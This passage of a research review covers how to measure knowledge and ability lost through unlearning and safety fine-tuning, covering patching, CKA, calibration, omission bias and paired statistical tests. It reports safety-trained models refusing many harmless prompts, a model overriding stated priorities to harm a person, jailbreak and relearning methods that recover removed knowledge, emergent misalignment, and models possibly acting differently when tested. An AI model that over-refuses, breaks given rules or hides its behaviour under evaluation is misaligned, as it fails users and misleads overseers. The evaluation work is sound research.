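Lee and colleagues designed patching, the winning metric, and also changed the formula for robustness. The original formula penalised a metric only if it showed more knowledge after compression. A metric whose score rose from 0.2 to 0.4 got 0.5, but one whose score fell from 0.4 to 0.2 got full marks. The new formula gives 0.67 in both cases. The change is reasonable, because compression can make a model write badly and so lower its ROUGE score without removing any knowledge. But the main comparison uses only the new formula, so it doesn't show whether patching would also have come first under the old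 one. Patching's faithfulness doesn't depend on this formula.

Patching also has an advantage over most answer-based metrics because it compares each model with one that certainly lacks the facts, but CKA had the same advantage and still did badly.

The ranking also changes with the type of model. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts both text and images. The truth ratio had the highest robustness of 13 metrics, at 0.996, but its faithfulness was only 0.814. ROUGE came second overall, behind BLEU, another measure of shared words. The two metrics most like ordinary benchmark scores, accuracy on classification and on fill-in-the-blank questions, barely separated the groups, with faithfulness of 0.604 and 0.626. Both scored above 0.95 for robustness, perhaps because they hardly respond to the knowledge and so change little.

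Combining metrics did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues calculated an overall forgetting score from eight of the metrics. The model that had learned the target facts scored 0.687, and the one that had never seen them scored 0.696. Several unlearned models scored higher than both, up to 0.781. A developer who simply tried to raise this score would therefore push the model past the score of one that had never seen the facts.

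### Models that fail the same tests but recover differently

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy, perplexity, membership inference and CKA on the same runs. Membership inference tests whether a model gives unusually high probability to a text, which may mean the text was in its training data. The main experiments made Yi-6B, an open model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, often in 100 successive rounds, then briefly retrained it to see what it recovered.

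They call forgetting catastrophic if it also damages performance on other material, and reversible if retraining restores performance on the removed text. These two distinctions give four regimes. Each arrow in the table runs from the score after unlearning to the score after retraining.

| Regime and example | Accuracy on removed text | Accuracy on retained text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% |
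| Reversible, not catastrophic: self-distillation, low learning rate | 46.5% → 79.5% | 59.4% → 65.1% |
| Reversible, catastrophic: gradient ascent, moderate learning rate | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic: gradient ascent, high learning rate | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Seemingly irreversible, not catastrophic: updates to selected parameters | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

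The last row shows the result a developer removing hazardous knowledge would want, but the test was easier because the team retrained that model on unrelated text and the other three on the removed text. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the removed text was enough to restore most of the lost accuracy.

Before retraining, the ordinary metrics hardly distinguished the two gradient-ascent models. Both had a perplexity too large to record, and both scored 0% on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K and about 19% on common-sense questions. Their membership-inference scores were 23 and 26. But after retraining, the first model's mathematics score recovered to 39.9%, slightly above the original 39.6%, while the second model's stayed at 0%.

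Accuracy had collapsed in both models, but internal measures showed lasting damage to the representations of only one. CKA with the original model was close to 1 for the model that recovered and low for the one that didn't. Xu and colleagues also measured how far each layer's average activation had moved along the original model's two main directions. The average distance was 11.5 for the model that recovered and 133 for the other.

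Membership inference was misleading. Retraining failed to repair the second model, which still got only 2.1% of the removed text right, but its membership inference score rose to 74.5, above the original 70.9. Xu and colleagues explain that retraining can raise the probability of the removed text faster than that of other text. This recreates the gap that the test measures, even in a model that is no longer usable.

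Perplexity and benchmark scores also disagreed. In one group of runs, the team applied six unlearning methods at a high learning rate and then retrained each model. Perplexity on retained text had risen from 7.8 to between 11.4 and 11.6 for all six models. Their mathematics scores ranged from 1.6% to 28.9%, so models with almost the same perplexity had lost very different amounts of measured ability. Some of the lowest scores may reflect trouble with the answer format rather than arithmetic.

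In another run, perplexity on retained text rose thirtyfold, from 7.8 to 232. Accuracy on that text fell only from 65.5% to 64.3%, and the mathematics score fell from 39.6% to 37.6%. A few confident mistakes could explain why perplexity changed so much more than the other two measures.

The four regimes have no exact boundaries, and their labels can hide disagreements between proxies. Xu and colleagues give one of the six retrained models, which had unlearned with NPO, as an example of mild forgetting that is easy to reverse. But retraining barely changed its accuracy on the removed text, from 71.6% to 71.2%, and cut its mathematics score from 24.7% to 2.0%.

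Behavioural tests and relearning can also disagree completely. In another collapsed model, paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak prompt, worked examples and compression all left accuracy on the removed text at or below 0.03%. Retraining on that text raised accuracy to 78.2%, and even retraining on the same amount of unrelated text raised it to 65.7%.

This is good evidence that the model's general ability survived, but weaker evidence that it still stored those particular abstracts. Much of a model's accuracy on such text comes from general skill in English, scientific writing and programming. The comparison doesn't include a model that was never trained on the removed text, so it can't separate that skill from memory of specific text.

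### Why CKA worked in one study and failed in the other

Xu and colleagues used CKA to test whether a collapsed network could recover, while Lee and colleagues used it to test whether a working model still retained 400 facts. CKA is based on relations between inputs, so it can easily detect a broad collapse, which changes how the model represents nearly every input. Losing 400 facts, however, may barely change the overall pattern of activations.

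They also used a different reference. Xu and colleagues compared each model with its original version, while Lee and colleagues measured how much closer unlearning had brought it to the retain model:

erasure = (CKA(unlearned, retain) − CKA(full, retain)) / (1 − CKA(full, retain))

Suppose the full and retain models already have a CKA of 0.98. If unlearning raises the CKA with the retain model to 0.99, the formula counts half of the knowledge as erased. An unrelated change that lowered CKA by 0.01 would return the score to zero. The score can also be zero when the facts are gone, if unlearning changed the representations in a way that training without the facts would not have.

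Xu and colleagues' results support this explanation. Gradient ascent moved Yi-6B's average activations by 0.5 to 12 on TOFU, compared with 10 to 133 on the abstracts and code at the same learning rates. They attribute the smaller shift to TOFU's short, similar entries. A high CKA is therefore useful evidence that fine-tuning has not broken the network as a whole, but it is very little evidence of whether the model still knows a few hundred particular facts.

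Even for predicting recovery, the best internal measure depends on how someone tries to recover the knowledge. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) compared a new measure with Xu and colleagues' measures across 54 unlearning configurations. The new measure better predicted recovery through examples in the prompt (absolute correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.38), while CKA was slightly better for prompts optimised to break the model's defences (0.37 compared with 0.32). Only 11 of the 44 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

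### From unlearning to alignment fine-tuning

A developer can't test faithfulness directly after ordinary alignment fine-tuning, because nobody knows which facts the model really lost. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing an unlearned model's representations with those of a model retrained without the target data. Alignment fine-tuning has no equivalent retrained model, since the developer hasn't chosen any facts to remove.

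If a metric can't separate models that know 400 facts from models that know none of them in these experiments, a developer has little reason to trust it to find ten missing facts after safety training. Success or a high ranking is less informative about alignment, because the models learned TOFU's facts in a short fine-tuning run, and facts from pretraining may be harder to displace or easier to recover.

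Patching can work without a retain model. Lee and colleagues skipped step 2 and ranked the 150 unlearned models by the average fall in log-probability alone. This ranking had a correlation of 0.994 with the original. After alignment fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model's hidden states could be patched into the reference model, which would take the place of the full model. But without a retain model the score has no fixed scale, so a fall of 0.3 nats could mean a small loss or a nearly complete one.

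A more serious problem with using patching this way is that hidden states from a tuned model often fail to work in its base model, as Du and colleagues found, and this failure would look like lost knowledge under patching. The test by Lee and colleagues avoided the problem because all of its models came from the same instruction-tuned version of Llama. After alignment, a patching result showing that a fact is intact is therefore more trustworthy than one showing that it is gone. Developers who want to confirm that hazardous knowledge was removed need a result of the second kind.

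The method in the study closest to refusal training taught models to answer "I don't know". One of these models had an average patching score of 0.076, so it still stored most of the facts it no longer gave. The score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" directly contradicts a yes or no and so changes the model more deeply. The test format may be a simpler explanation. For most questions, the test supplies the opening of the correct answer, such as "The author's full name is", which takes the model past the point where it would decline. A yes-or-no answer has no such opening, so its high score may partly measure the model's tendency to decline.

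## Does safety training cost reasoning, moral judgement or calibration, and would the proxies show it?

Some reasoning models have lost much of their ability to solve hard problems because of safety training, though newer methods avoid most of this loss. Ordinary benchmarks show the loss clearly, but they are much less likely to show that a model has become overconfident, gives a narrower range of answers or favours inaction in moral dilemmas. These changes matter for safety as well as usefulness, because a model that misjudges a situation or its own reliability can do harm even if it refuses every openly harmful request.

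### Reasoning scores after safety training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason at length before answering. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They compared two datasets. Every response in DirectRefusal is a refusal after the same short piece of reasoning, while the reasoning in SafeChain is much longer.

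The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a wider set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that received a harmful answer.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1, before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
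| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered average accuracy by 31 points, to below that of the Qwen model before it learned to reason at length. SafeChain lowered it by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions, so the smaller loss may partly reflect weaker safety training.

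Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning without making it safer, so the loss is not always the trade-off that Huang and colleagues describe. When they trained another model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, but its rate of harmful answers barely changed, going from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA with the same data. A DeepSeek-R1 model also wrote the SafeChain responses, so Huang and colleagues suggest that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would write itself.

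### Two ways to reduce the cost

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. They asked the model to rewrite the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the result. If a rewrite ran too long or turned into commentary on the task, they kept the original.

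Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut the model's average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples cut it to 48.7%. The model's rate of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original examples and to 96.3% with the rewritten ones. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that models forget less when they learn from text they were already likely to produce.

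In one run, the team trained only small added components instead of the whole model. Training on the rewritten examples raised safety to 98.7%, with a reasoning average of 59.2%, slightly above the original model's. The matching run on the original examples left safety unchanged at 38.3%, as if the model had learned almost nothing, so comparing the two runs provides little evidence about whether rewriting prevented a loss in reasoning. But the successful run shows that this model could learn to refuse nearly all harmful requests without a measurable loss on these tests.

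Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use reinforcement learning and mix ordinary reasoning problems with the harmful requests. At each step, they calculate one gradient for safety, s, and one for reasoning, g. If following s would make reasoning worse, they remove the part that conflicts:

corrected s = s − (min(0, s · g) / ‖g‖²) · g

Here s · g is negative when the two gradients conflict. The corrected gradient is then at right angles to g, so a very small step along it leaves reasoning unchanged. Real steps are larger, so the method limits the damage to reasoning but may not prevent all of it.

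On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average score over five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. With five rival methods, it fell to between 60.0% and 63.5%. But the score on LiveCodeBench, one of the two programming tests, fell further than the average, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Training on the ordinary problems may also have made up for some losses, since the LiveCodeBench score was 30.1% without it.

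### Lost skill or lost habit?

DirectRefusal trains the model on the same short piece of reasoning thousands of times, so the model may have learned to think briefly about everything, including mathematics, and stopped using a skill it still has. The smaller losses with SafeChain's long reasoning and with the rewritten examples fit this explanation.

Xie and colleagues also compared the original model's solutions to mathematics problems with those of the safety-trained versions. As they added more of the original safety examples, the solutions became less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they instead held the total at 600 examples and raised the share that were rewritten from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. They conclude that the shift in the model's output is a main cause of the loss. But a short solution shares few words with a long one, so the lower similarity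 may only reflect shorter reasoning.

Refusals could also account for some of the lost points. After training on DirectRefusal, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with only 49.8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 100%. It might also refuse a chemistry question in GPQA, and the grader would mark the refusal wrong.

Neither study tried to restore the lost ability, so the skill itself may be damaged. A researcher could make the safety-trained model reason for as long as the original did and see whether its score recovers. Another test would be to train it briefly on long solutions to unrelated problems, using a model that never learned to reason at length as the control.

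Benchmarks are a good proxy for this loss because it is large and affects many problems, but they still need a reliable reference score. On MMLU-Pro, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the 57.4% of the Qwen model that Xie and colleagues used for comparison. The answer format or the 5,000-token limit probably lowered the score, since learning to reason is unlikely to have removed half of the model's knowledge.

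Perplexity on worked solutions could easily miss that a model has stopped writing out its reasoning, because the text supplies the reasoning and the model only has to predict the next token. KL divergence on mathematics prompts should detect the change, since the fine-tuned model's token probabilities differ from the original model's as soon as the original would normally start a long solution.

### Recognising harm

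A model can give more safe answers while its reasoning about danger gets worse. Sun and colleagues used the Beyond Safe Answer (BSA) benchmark, which scores the reasoning about risky requests separately from the final answers. Before safety training, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 85.1% of the requests safely, and its reasoning passed 38.4% of the time. After reinforcement learning with PPO and a single reward for safe responses, it answered 98.3% safely, but its reasoning passed only 12.3% of the time.

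The same method instead raised the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score, from 24.6% to 46.0%. SAVeR², which directly rewards reasoning that assesses the danger, raised the larger model's score to 76.3%. Such a reward may teach a model to write out judgements it could already make, just as PPO may have taught the larger model to leave them out. The scores therefore measure how well a model's written reasoning deals with danger, and are only indirect evidence of which dangers the model can recognise.

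Reasoning benchmarks also miss refusals of harmless requests, which are another sign of poor judgement. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.7% of harmless test prompts. After SAVeR² it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if training also included harmless examples. Matching safety scores suggest that the version with the 47.7% refusal rate is the same one that kept its reasoning average almost intact.

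Xie and colleagues found that training on just ten safety examples raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, depending on the dataset. They take this as evidence that safety training activates knowledge the model already has. But compliance with harmless prompts fell from 100% to between 30.2% and 51.8%, so the ten examples may mostly have taught the model to refuse anything that looks suspicious. Training on one full dataset of 959 examples, which included harmless requests and reasons for answering them, kept compliance at 81.2%.

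A developer therefore needs to test the model on harmful and harmless requests together, and to test its knowledge of the underlying facts separately. The main results of these three studies don't include questions about everyday hazards, such as which cleaning products release poisonous gas when mixed. A model could lose those facts, refuse more requests and still do well on all the safety tests described here.

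### A preference for doing nothing

Chatbot tuning also seems to have changed how at least one model handles moral dilemmas. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that several language models had a stronger omission bias than a representative US sample of 285 people. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

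The researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version showed both biases, while the pretrained version showed neither. Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither, so fine-tuning does not always cause them. This is the most direct evidence here that alignment fine-tuning changed moral judgement, though it comes from one model family. A pretrained model may also look unbiased partly because its answers are inconsistent in both directions.

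*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures omission bias with pairs of questions. In one pair, a deer is badly injured and a friend could end its suffering. The first question is whether you will have your friend kill the deer. In the second, your friend is about to kill it, and you must say whether you will stop them. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other, so its answers are inconsistent about whether the deer should be killed.

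Across 218 such pairs, Gemma-3-12B answered "no" to both questions 55.0% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 29.8%. Llama 3.1 did so 49.1% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 11.0% with 70 billion. Random answers would give 25%. The team chose dilemmas that tend to produce the bias, so these rates are higher than they would be for ordinary questions. "No" also always meant inaction, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from the tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

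Models answered more consistently when prompted to consider moral principles first. If a prompt is enough to improve the answers, the models had not completely lost the ability to reason about these cases. But some of the reduction in omission bias came from models answering "yes" to both questions instead, which is no more consistent.

### Following moral rules

Some models also fail to apply moral priorities that the prompt spells out. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten instruction-tuned models 90 dilemmas, with and without a ranked list of rules. One list puts reducing harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another puts avoiding direct harm to a person above reducing the total number harmed.

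In four of the dilemmas, one death would save five people. Every model pulled a lever to divert a trolley in over 90% of runs. But nine of the ten models moved towards inaction in more than half of their runs when they had to push a person in front of the trolley, even when the rules required the push. They were even less willing to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for their organs.

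The numbers are the same in all four cases, so an inability to compare one death with five can't explain the difference. Singh and colleagues attribute it to safety training, which teaches models to avoid text associated with harm. This is plausible, but they didn't test any pretrained models. People also treat the lever and the push differently, so the models may have learned the distinction from human writing. Whatever the cause, many developers would welcome a model that won't choose to kill a patient because a prompt told it to.

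Other results suggest weak reasoning. Models followed the rule against direct harm much more reliably than the rule to minimise the number harmed, which requires comparing outcomes. In a dilemma about a fire, Command-R 7B was instructed to put humans before robots but chose to push a worker off a ledge to save four robots, which a model that was only avoiding harm would not have done. Its stated reason was that the robots could help in future rescues.

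Across all the dilemmas and rule lists, between 14.0% and 27.4% of each model's usual choices were wrong both with and without the rules. To find out why, one could ask the model which option the rules require, without asking it to choose. If it answers correctly, it can work out what the rules require but doesn't choose accordingly. If it answers wrongly, either its reasoning is faulty or the prompt is unclear.

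General benchmarks can easily miss these changes, as they missed the change in models' ratings of animal minds after safety training. A moral test that asks each question once would also miss the inconsistency over the deer, because each "no" answer is reasonable on its own. Paired questions are therefore the best of these proxies for omission bias, but they need a version in which "yes" means doing nothing.

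### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The calibrated model is 90% confident in 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% confident in the other 50, 25 of which are right. The overconfident model is 95% confident in every answer. Their accuracy is the same, but only the calibrated model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

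The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) · |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

The cautious model's ECE is 0 and the overconfident model's is 0.25. A model that was 70% confident in every answer would also have an ECE of 0, although its confidence would not help a user judge which answers to trust. The Brier score detects this problem better. It averages the squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The cautious model scores 0.17, the one that is always 70% confident scores 0.21, and the overconfident one scores 0.27, where lower is better.

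### Confidence before and after fine-tuning

In an early case of calibration loss, documented in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, RLHF made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right (discussed in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) later found that the pretrained Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

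*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of damage in three more model families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. It measured a model's confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, every fine-tuned model was less well calibrated than its pretrained version. OLMo 2's developers published versions from several training stages, and each kind of fine-tuning had made calibration worse.

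They then tried to recover the lost calibration in two ways. They gave the fine-tuned model's answer to the pretrained model and used the probabilities from that model as the confidence. They also trained a linear map to approximate the pretrained model's final hidden states from the fine-tuned model's, and passed the result through the pretrained output layer. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA.

| Fine-tuned model | Its own confidence | Pretrained model's confidence | Linear map |
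|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

The linear map can't check whether an answer is right, so it must be using information that is still in the fine-tuned model's hidden states. Much of the calibration therefore seems to survive fine-tuning in hidden form. But the pretrained model may also assign low probability to the chatbot's wording, which would lower its confidence in every answer and correct some of the overconfidence by accident. Recovery was weaker on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, where the linear map reduced Llama's ECE only from 0.453 to 0.249.

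Overconfidence has several possible causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during RLHF, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. Preference training can also produce overconfidence when the reward has no such bias.

### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that standard preference training gives the majority's favourite answer far more probability than its share of the vote. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The argument has three steps:

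1. The usual model of preferences turns the vote into a difference in reward, log(p / (1 − p)).
2. RLHF maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β).
3. The odds of A over B are therefore the original odds multiplied by (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β.

DPO has the same optimum, and β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives answers A and B equal probability, an 80% preference for A among raters becomes odds of 4^10, or about a million to one. The trained model then gives A 99.9999% of the time. A 55% majority would become a probability of about 88%.

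Suppose the answer raters prefer is correct in 80% of cases. A model that gives it a probability of 80% is calibrated. If training raises that probability to almost 100%, the model's top answer stays the same, so accuracy remains 80% while expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to about 0.20. A benchmark that scores only the top answer would show no change.

The theorem describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. Strengthening the majority's preference can also be useful when disagreement comes from careless ratings. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for their experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be noise. Their method replaces the single β with separate controls for variety and closeness to the reference model. They report that it improves calibration on multiple-choice questions and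 success on hard mathematics problems when the model gets several attempts.

### A narrower range of answers

Testing with several attempts per problem helps because a model that always uses the same method keeps failing when that method is wrong. This lack of variety also matters for questions with no single right answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found less varied output after each successive stage of alignment. It also cites evidence that instruction tuning makes models better at predicting the consensus view but worse at representing disagreement.

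Fine-tuning can also make models worse at simulating people. Pretrained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families predicted human behaviour in experiments with about 208,000 participants better than fine-tuned versions did, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*.

Hu and colleagues argue that unnecessary refusals are a form of miscalibration too, because the model acts as if a harmless request were much more likely to be harmful than it is. This is a useful way to think about the harmless prompts that SAVeR² made its model refuse. It doesn't show that refusals and overconfidence have the same cause, and Hu and colleagues don't claim this.

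### Which proxies show overconfidence?

Perplexity on the answers to factual questions would rise if a model became more confident in its mistakes, but the score alone wouldn't show whether confidence or accuracy had changed. KL divergence would also rise if the model concentrated its probability on one answer, but it could rise just as well from a harmless preference for one wording. Given what Du and colleagues found, unchanged entropy neurons would be only weak evidence that calibration was intact.

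ECE and the Brier score test calibration directly and need only a confidence value and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. A developer has to choose whether to test the model's token probabilities or the percentages it states, because the first may be well calibrated when the second are not. Most users see only the text. To measure how varied the model's answers are, the developer can ask the same question many times and count the distinct answers.

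Most benchmarks already provide what is needed to measure calibration, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

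## How should one choose and run the measurements?

Developers should decide what they want to know before they choose a proxy, because each proxy misses some kinds of loss. Benchmarks are largely enough for a company that fine-tunes a customer-service model and mainly wants to know that it hasn't damaged the model's abilities. They are little help to a laboratory that is about to publish a model trained to unlearn biology, because the laboratory needs to know whether an outsider could restore that knowledge.

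### Matching the measurement to the question

| Question | Measure first | Then check | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did fine-tuning damage the model broadly? | Several benchmarks, compared item by item | Perplexity on varied text, and CKA with the reference model | Narrow losses in subjects that no benchmark covers |
| Did it lose particular facts? | Written questions about those facts, asked several times | Rewordings, worked examples and multiple choice | A fact that none of these prompts reach will look lost |
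| Did its default behaviour change? | Plain prompts, harmful and harmless, with answers sorted by type | The same prompts on a control model, with and without reasoning | The model may behave differently when it suspects a test |
| Is hazardous knowledge really gone? | Multiple choice and worked examples | Relearning tests and decoding, compared with a model that never learned the subject | A stronger method may still recover the knowledge |

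For knowledge that protects people, the tests of facts and default behaviour are usually enough, because such knowledge is nearly as bad hidden as erased.

Before publishing a model, a developer should run the relearning test for hazardous knowledge, even after measuring Lee and colleagues' patching score. They suggest 0.77 as the dividing line for this score because it best separated models that knew a set of invented facts from models that didn't, but that result comes from 400 facts about fictional authors in a small model. They also suggest that developers could rely on the score instead of repeating every test after compression and further training, since neither changes it much. This would save time when ranking many candidates.

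### When two measurements disagree

The readings in this table are the likeliest ones, given the cases in earlier sections, but each needs a further test.

| Pattern | Likeliest reading | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity rises, but answers to test items stay the same | A shift in style | Measure perplexity only on the tokens that carry facts |
| The average is flat, but many items change | An exchange of knowledge, plus some chance | Run the reference model twice and count the changes |
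| Refusals rise, but multiple-choice scores hold | Withheld knowledge | Ask for the same facts in harmless contexts |
| Accuracy falls, but recovers after brief training | Hidden knowledge | Give the same training to a model that never learned the subject |
| Accuracy falls with one prompt but not another | A change in answer format | Mark the answers by hand |
| CKA stays high, but answers about one subject change | A narrow loss, or new refusals | Patch the hidden states for those facts |
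| Hazardous and general scores fall together | Broad damage | Train briefly on unrelated text and retest both |
| Accuracy holds, but perplexity on correct answers rises | More confident mistakes | Measure calibration error and the Brier score |

Suppose a model names the hazards of 90 out of 100 poisons before refusal training and 60 afterwards, while its multiple-choice score doesn't change. The model is most likely withholding the missing answers. If 25 of the 30 return when the question describes a spill at work, the model retained at least those 25. The other five may be withheld or erased, but the developer can add them to the next round of training without finding out which.

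Almost any pair of scores is easy to explain afterwards, so the developer should write down beforehand which result would count against each interpretation.

### How much changes by chance?

A model can give different answers to the same question even without further training. Developers usually have models generate text with some randomness, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that small models often gave inconsistent answers when asked the same multiple-choice question again.

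Removing the randomness doesn't fully solve this. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had models always choose the most probable token, and varied only the type and number of graphics processors and how many prompts they handled at once. Across 12 such setups using 16-bit numbers, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 and 1.04 points on MATH500, a much larger test. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviations fell to zero and 0.12 points.

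This happens because a computer rounds as it adds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of a long chain of reasoning may then change too.

A developer should run the reference model at least twice, with different random seeds, and count how many answers change between the runs. Repeating a run without randomness on the same machine could underestimate how many answers change by chance. The answers would be nearly identical, whereas even a trivial change to the parameters could alter those where the model was nearly undecided.

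The fine-tuned model needs repeated runs too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has less effect on models whose token probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Alignment fine-tuning often pushes token probabilities toward those extremes, so the two models' scores may not be equally noisy.

Training also adds random variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than random variation in the test alone would explain, while on HellaSwag fewer did. A significant difference can therefore come from the seed alone. Fine-tuning several copies with different seeds shows whether a loss appears each time.

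### Choosing a control and a prompt

Developers also need a control model like Kaplan's, trained on an equal amount of harmless data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of prompts in that data matters. The paper studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts.

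They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and trained a control for each. For 12 of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible, bad behaviour rose by an average of 0.233 in the misaligned versions and fell by an average of 0.023 in the controls.

The remaining control used secure code and shared fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code data. One model trained on it scored 0.275, while no other control scored above 0.090. Some of that model's change under insecure code may therefore come from training on any code, secure or insecure.

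Refusal training can't have such a close control, because a good answer to a harmful prompt is usually also a refusal. The nearest substitute pairs helpful answers with harmless requests on the same subjects, such as how to store methanol safely.

Each model also needs a prompt that suits it. The developer should choose these prompts using questions outside the test and try the same number of prompts on each model, because a model that got more attempts would have an advantage.

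### A paired test

Suppose the reference model and the fine-tuned model answer the same 2,000 questions. The fine-tuned model gets 90 wrong that the reference got right, and gets 60 right that the reference got wrong. Accuracy falls by 30 out of 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points.

The other 1,850 questions don't show which model is better, because both models were right or both were wrong. If fine-tuning made no difference overall, each of the 150 changed answers would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Losses minus gains would then average zero, with a standard deviation of √150, or about 12.2:

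z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained) = 30 / √150 = 2.45

The exact version of this calculation is McNemar's test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used to compare two language models on Yiddish. Here it gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.018. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy is about 0.3 to 2.7 points.

Treating the two runs as unrelated tests would hide this drop. If the reference scored 70%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.46 points instead of 0.61, and z would be only about 1.0. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that pairing improves precision without requiring extra questions.

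A p-value of 0.018 is weaker evidence if the developer runs many tests. Among the 57 subjects in MMLU, about one would have a p-value this low by chance alone.

### Why 90 lost items may not be 90 lost facts

The test shows that losses probably outnumber gains, but some of the 150 changes may be noise. Suppose the reference model gets 220 of the questions right half the time. Two runs of that model would give different results on about 110 of them, with roughly 55 changes in each direction. If fine-tuning left those questions as uncertain as before, about 55 of the 90 losses and 55 of the 60 gains would be due to chance. That would leave about 35 real losses and 5 real gains.

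Asking each question five times separates these cases much better. The developer could count a fact as lost only if the reference model is right all five times and the fine-tuned model is wrong all five times. If the chance of a correct answer hasn't changed, the probability of this result is at most 1 in 1,024, whatever that chance is, so 2,000 questions should produce no more than about two false alarms on average. But this rule misses facts that the fine-tuned model still gives, only less reliably.

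Repeated answers also make the overall comparison more sensitive. Wang found that noise from run to run was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, so two typical models must differ by about 11 points before an unpaired test finds a significant difference. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

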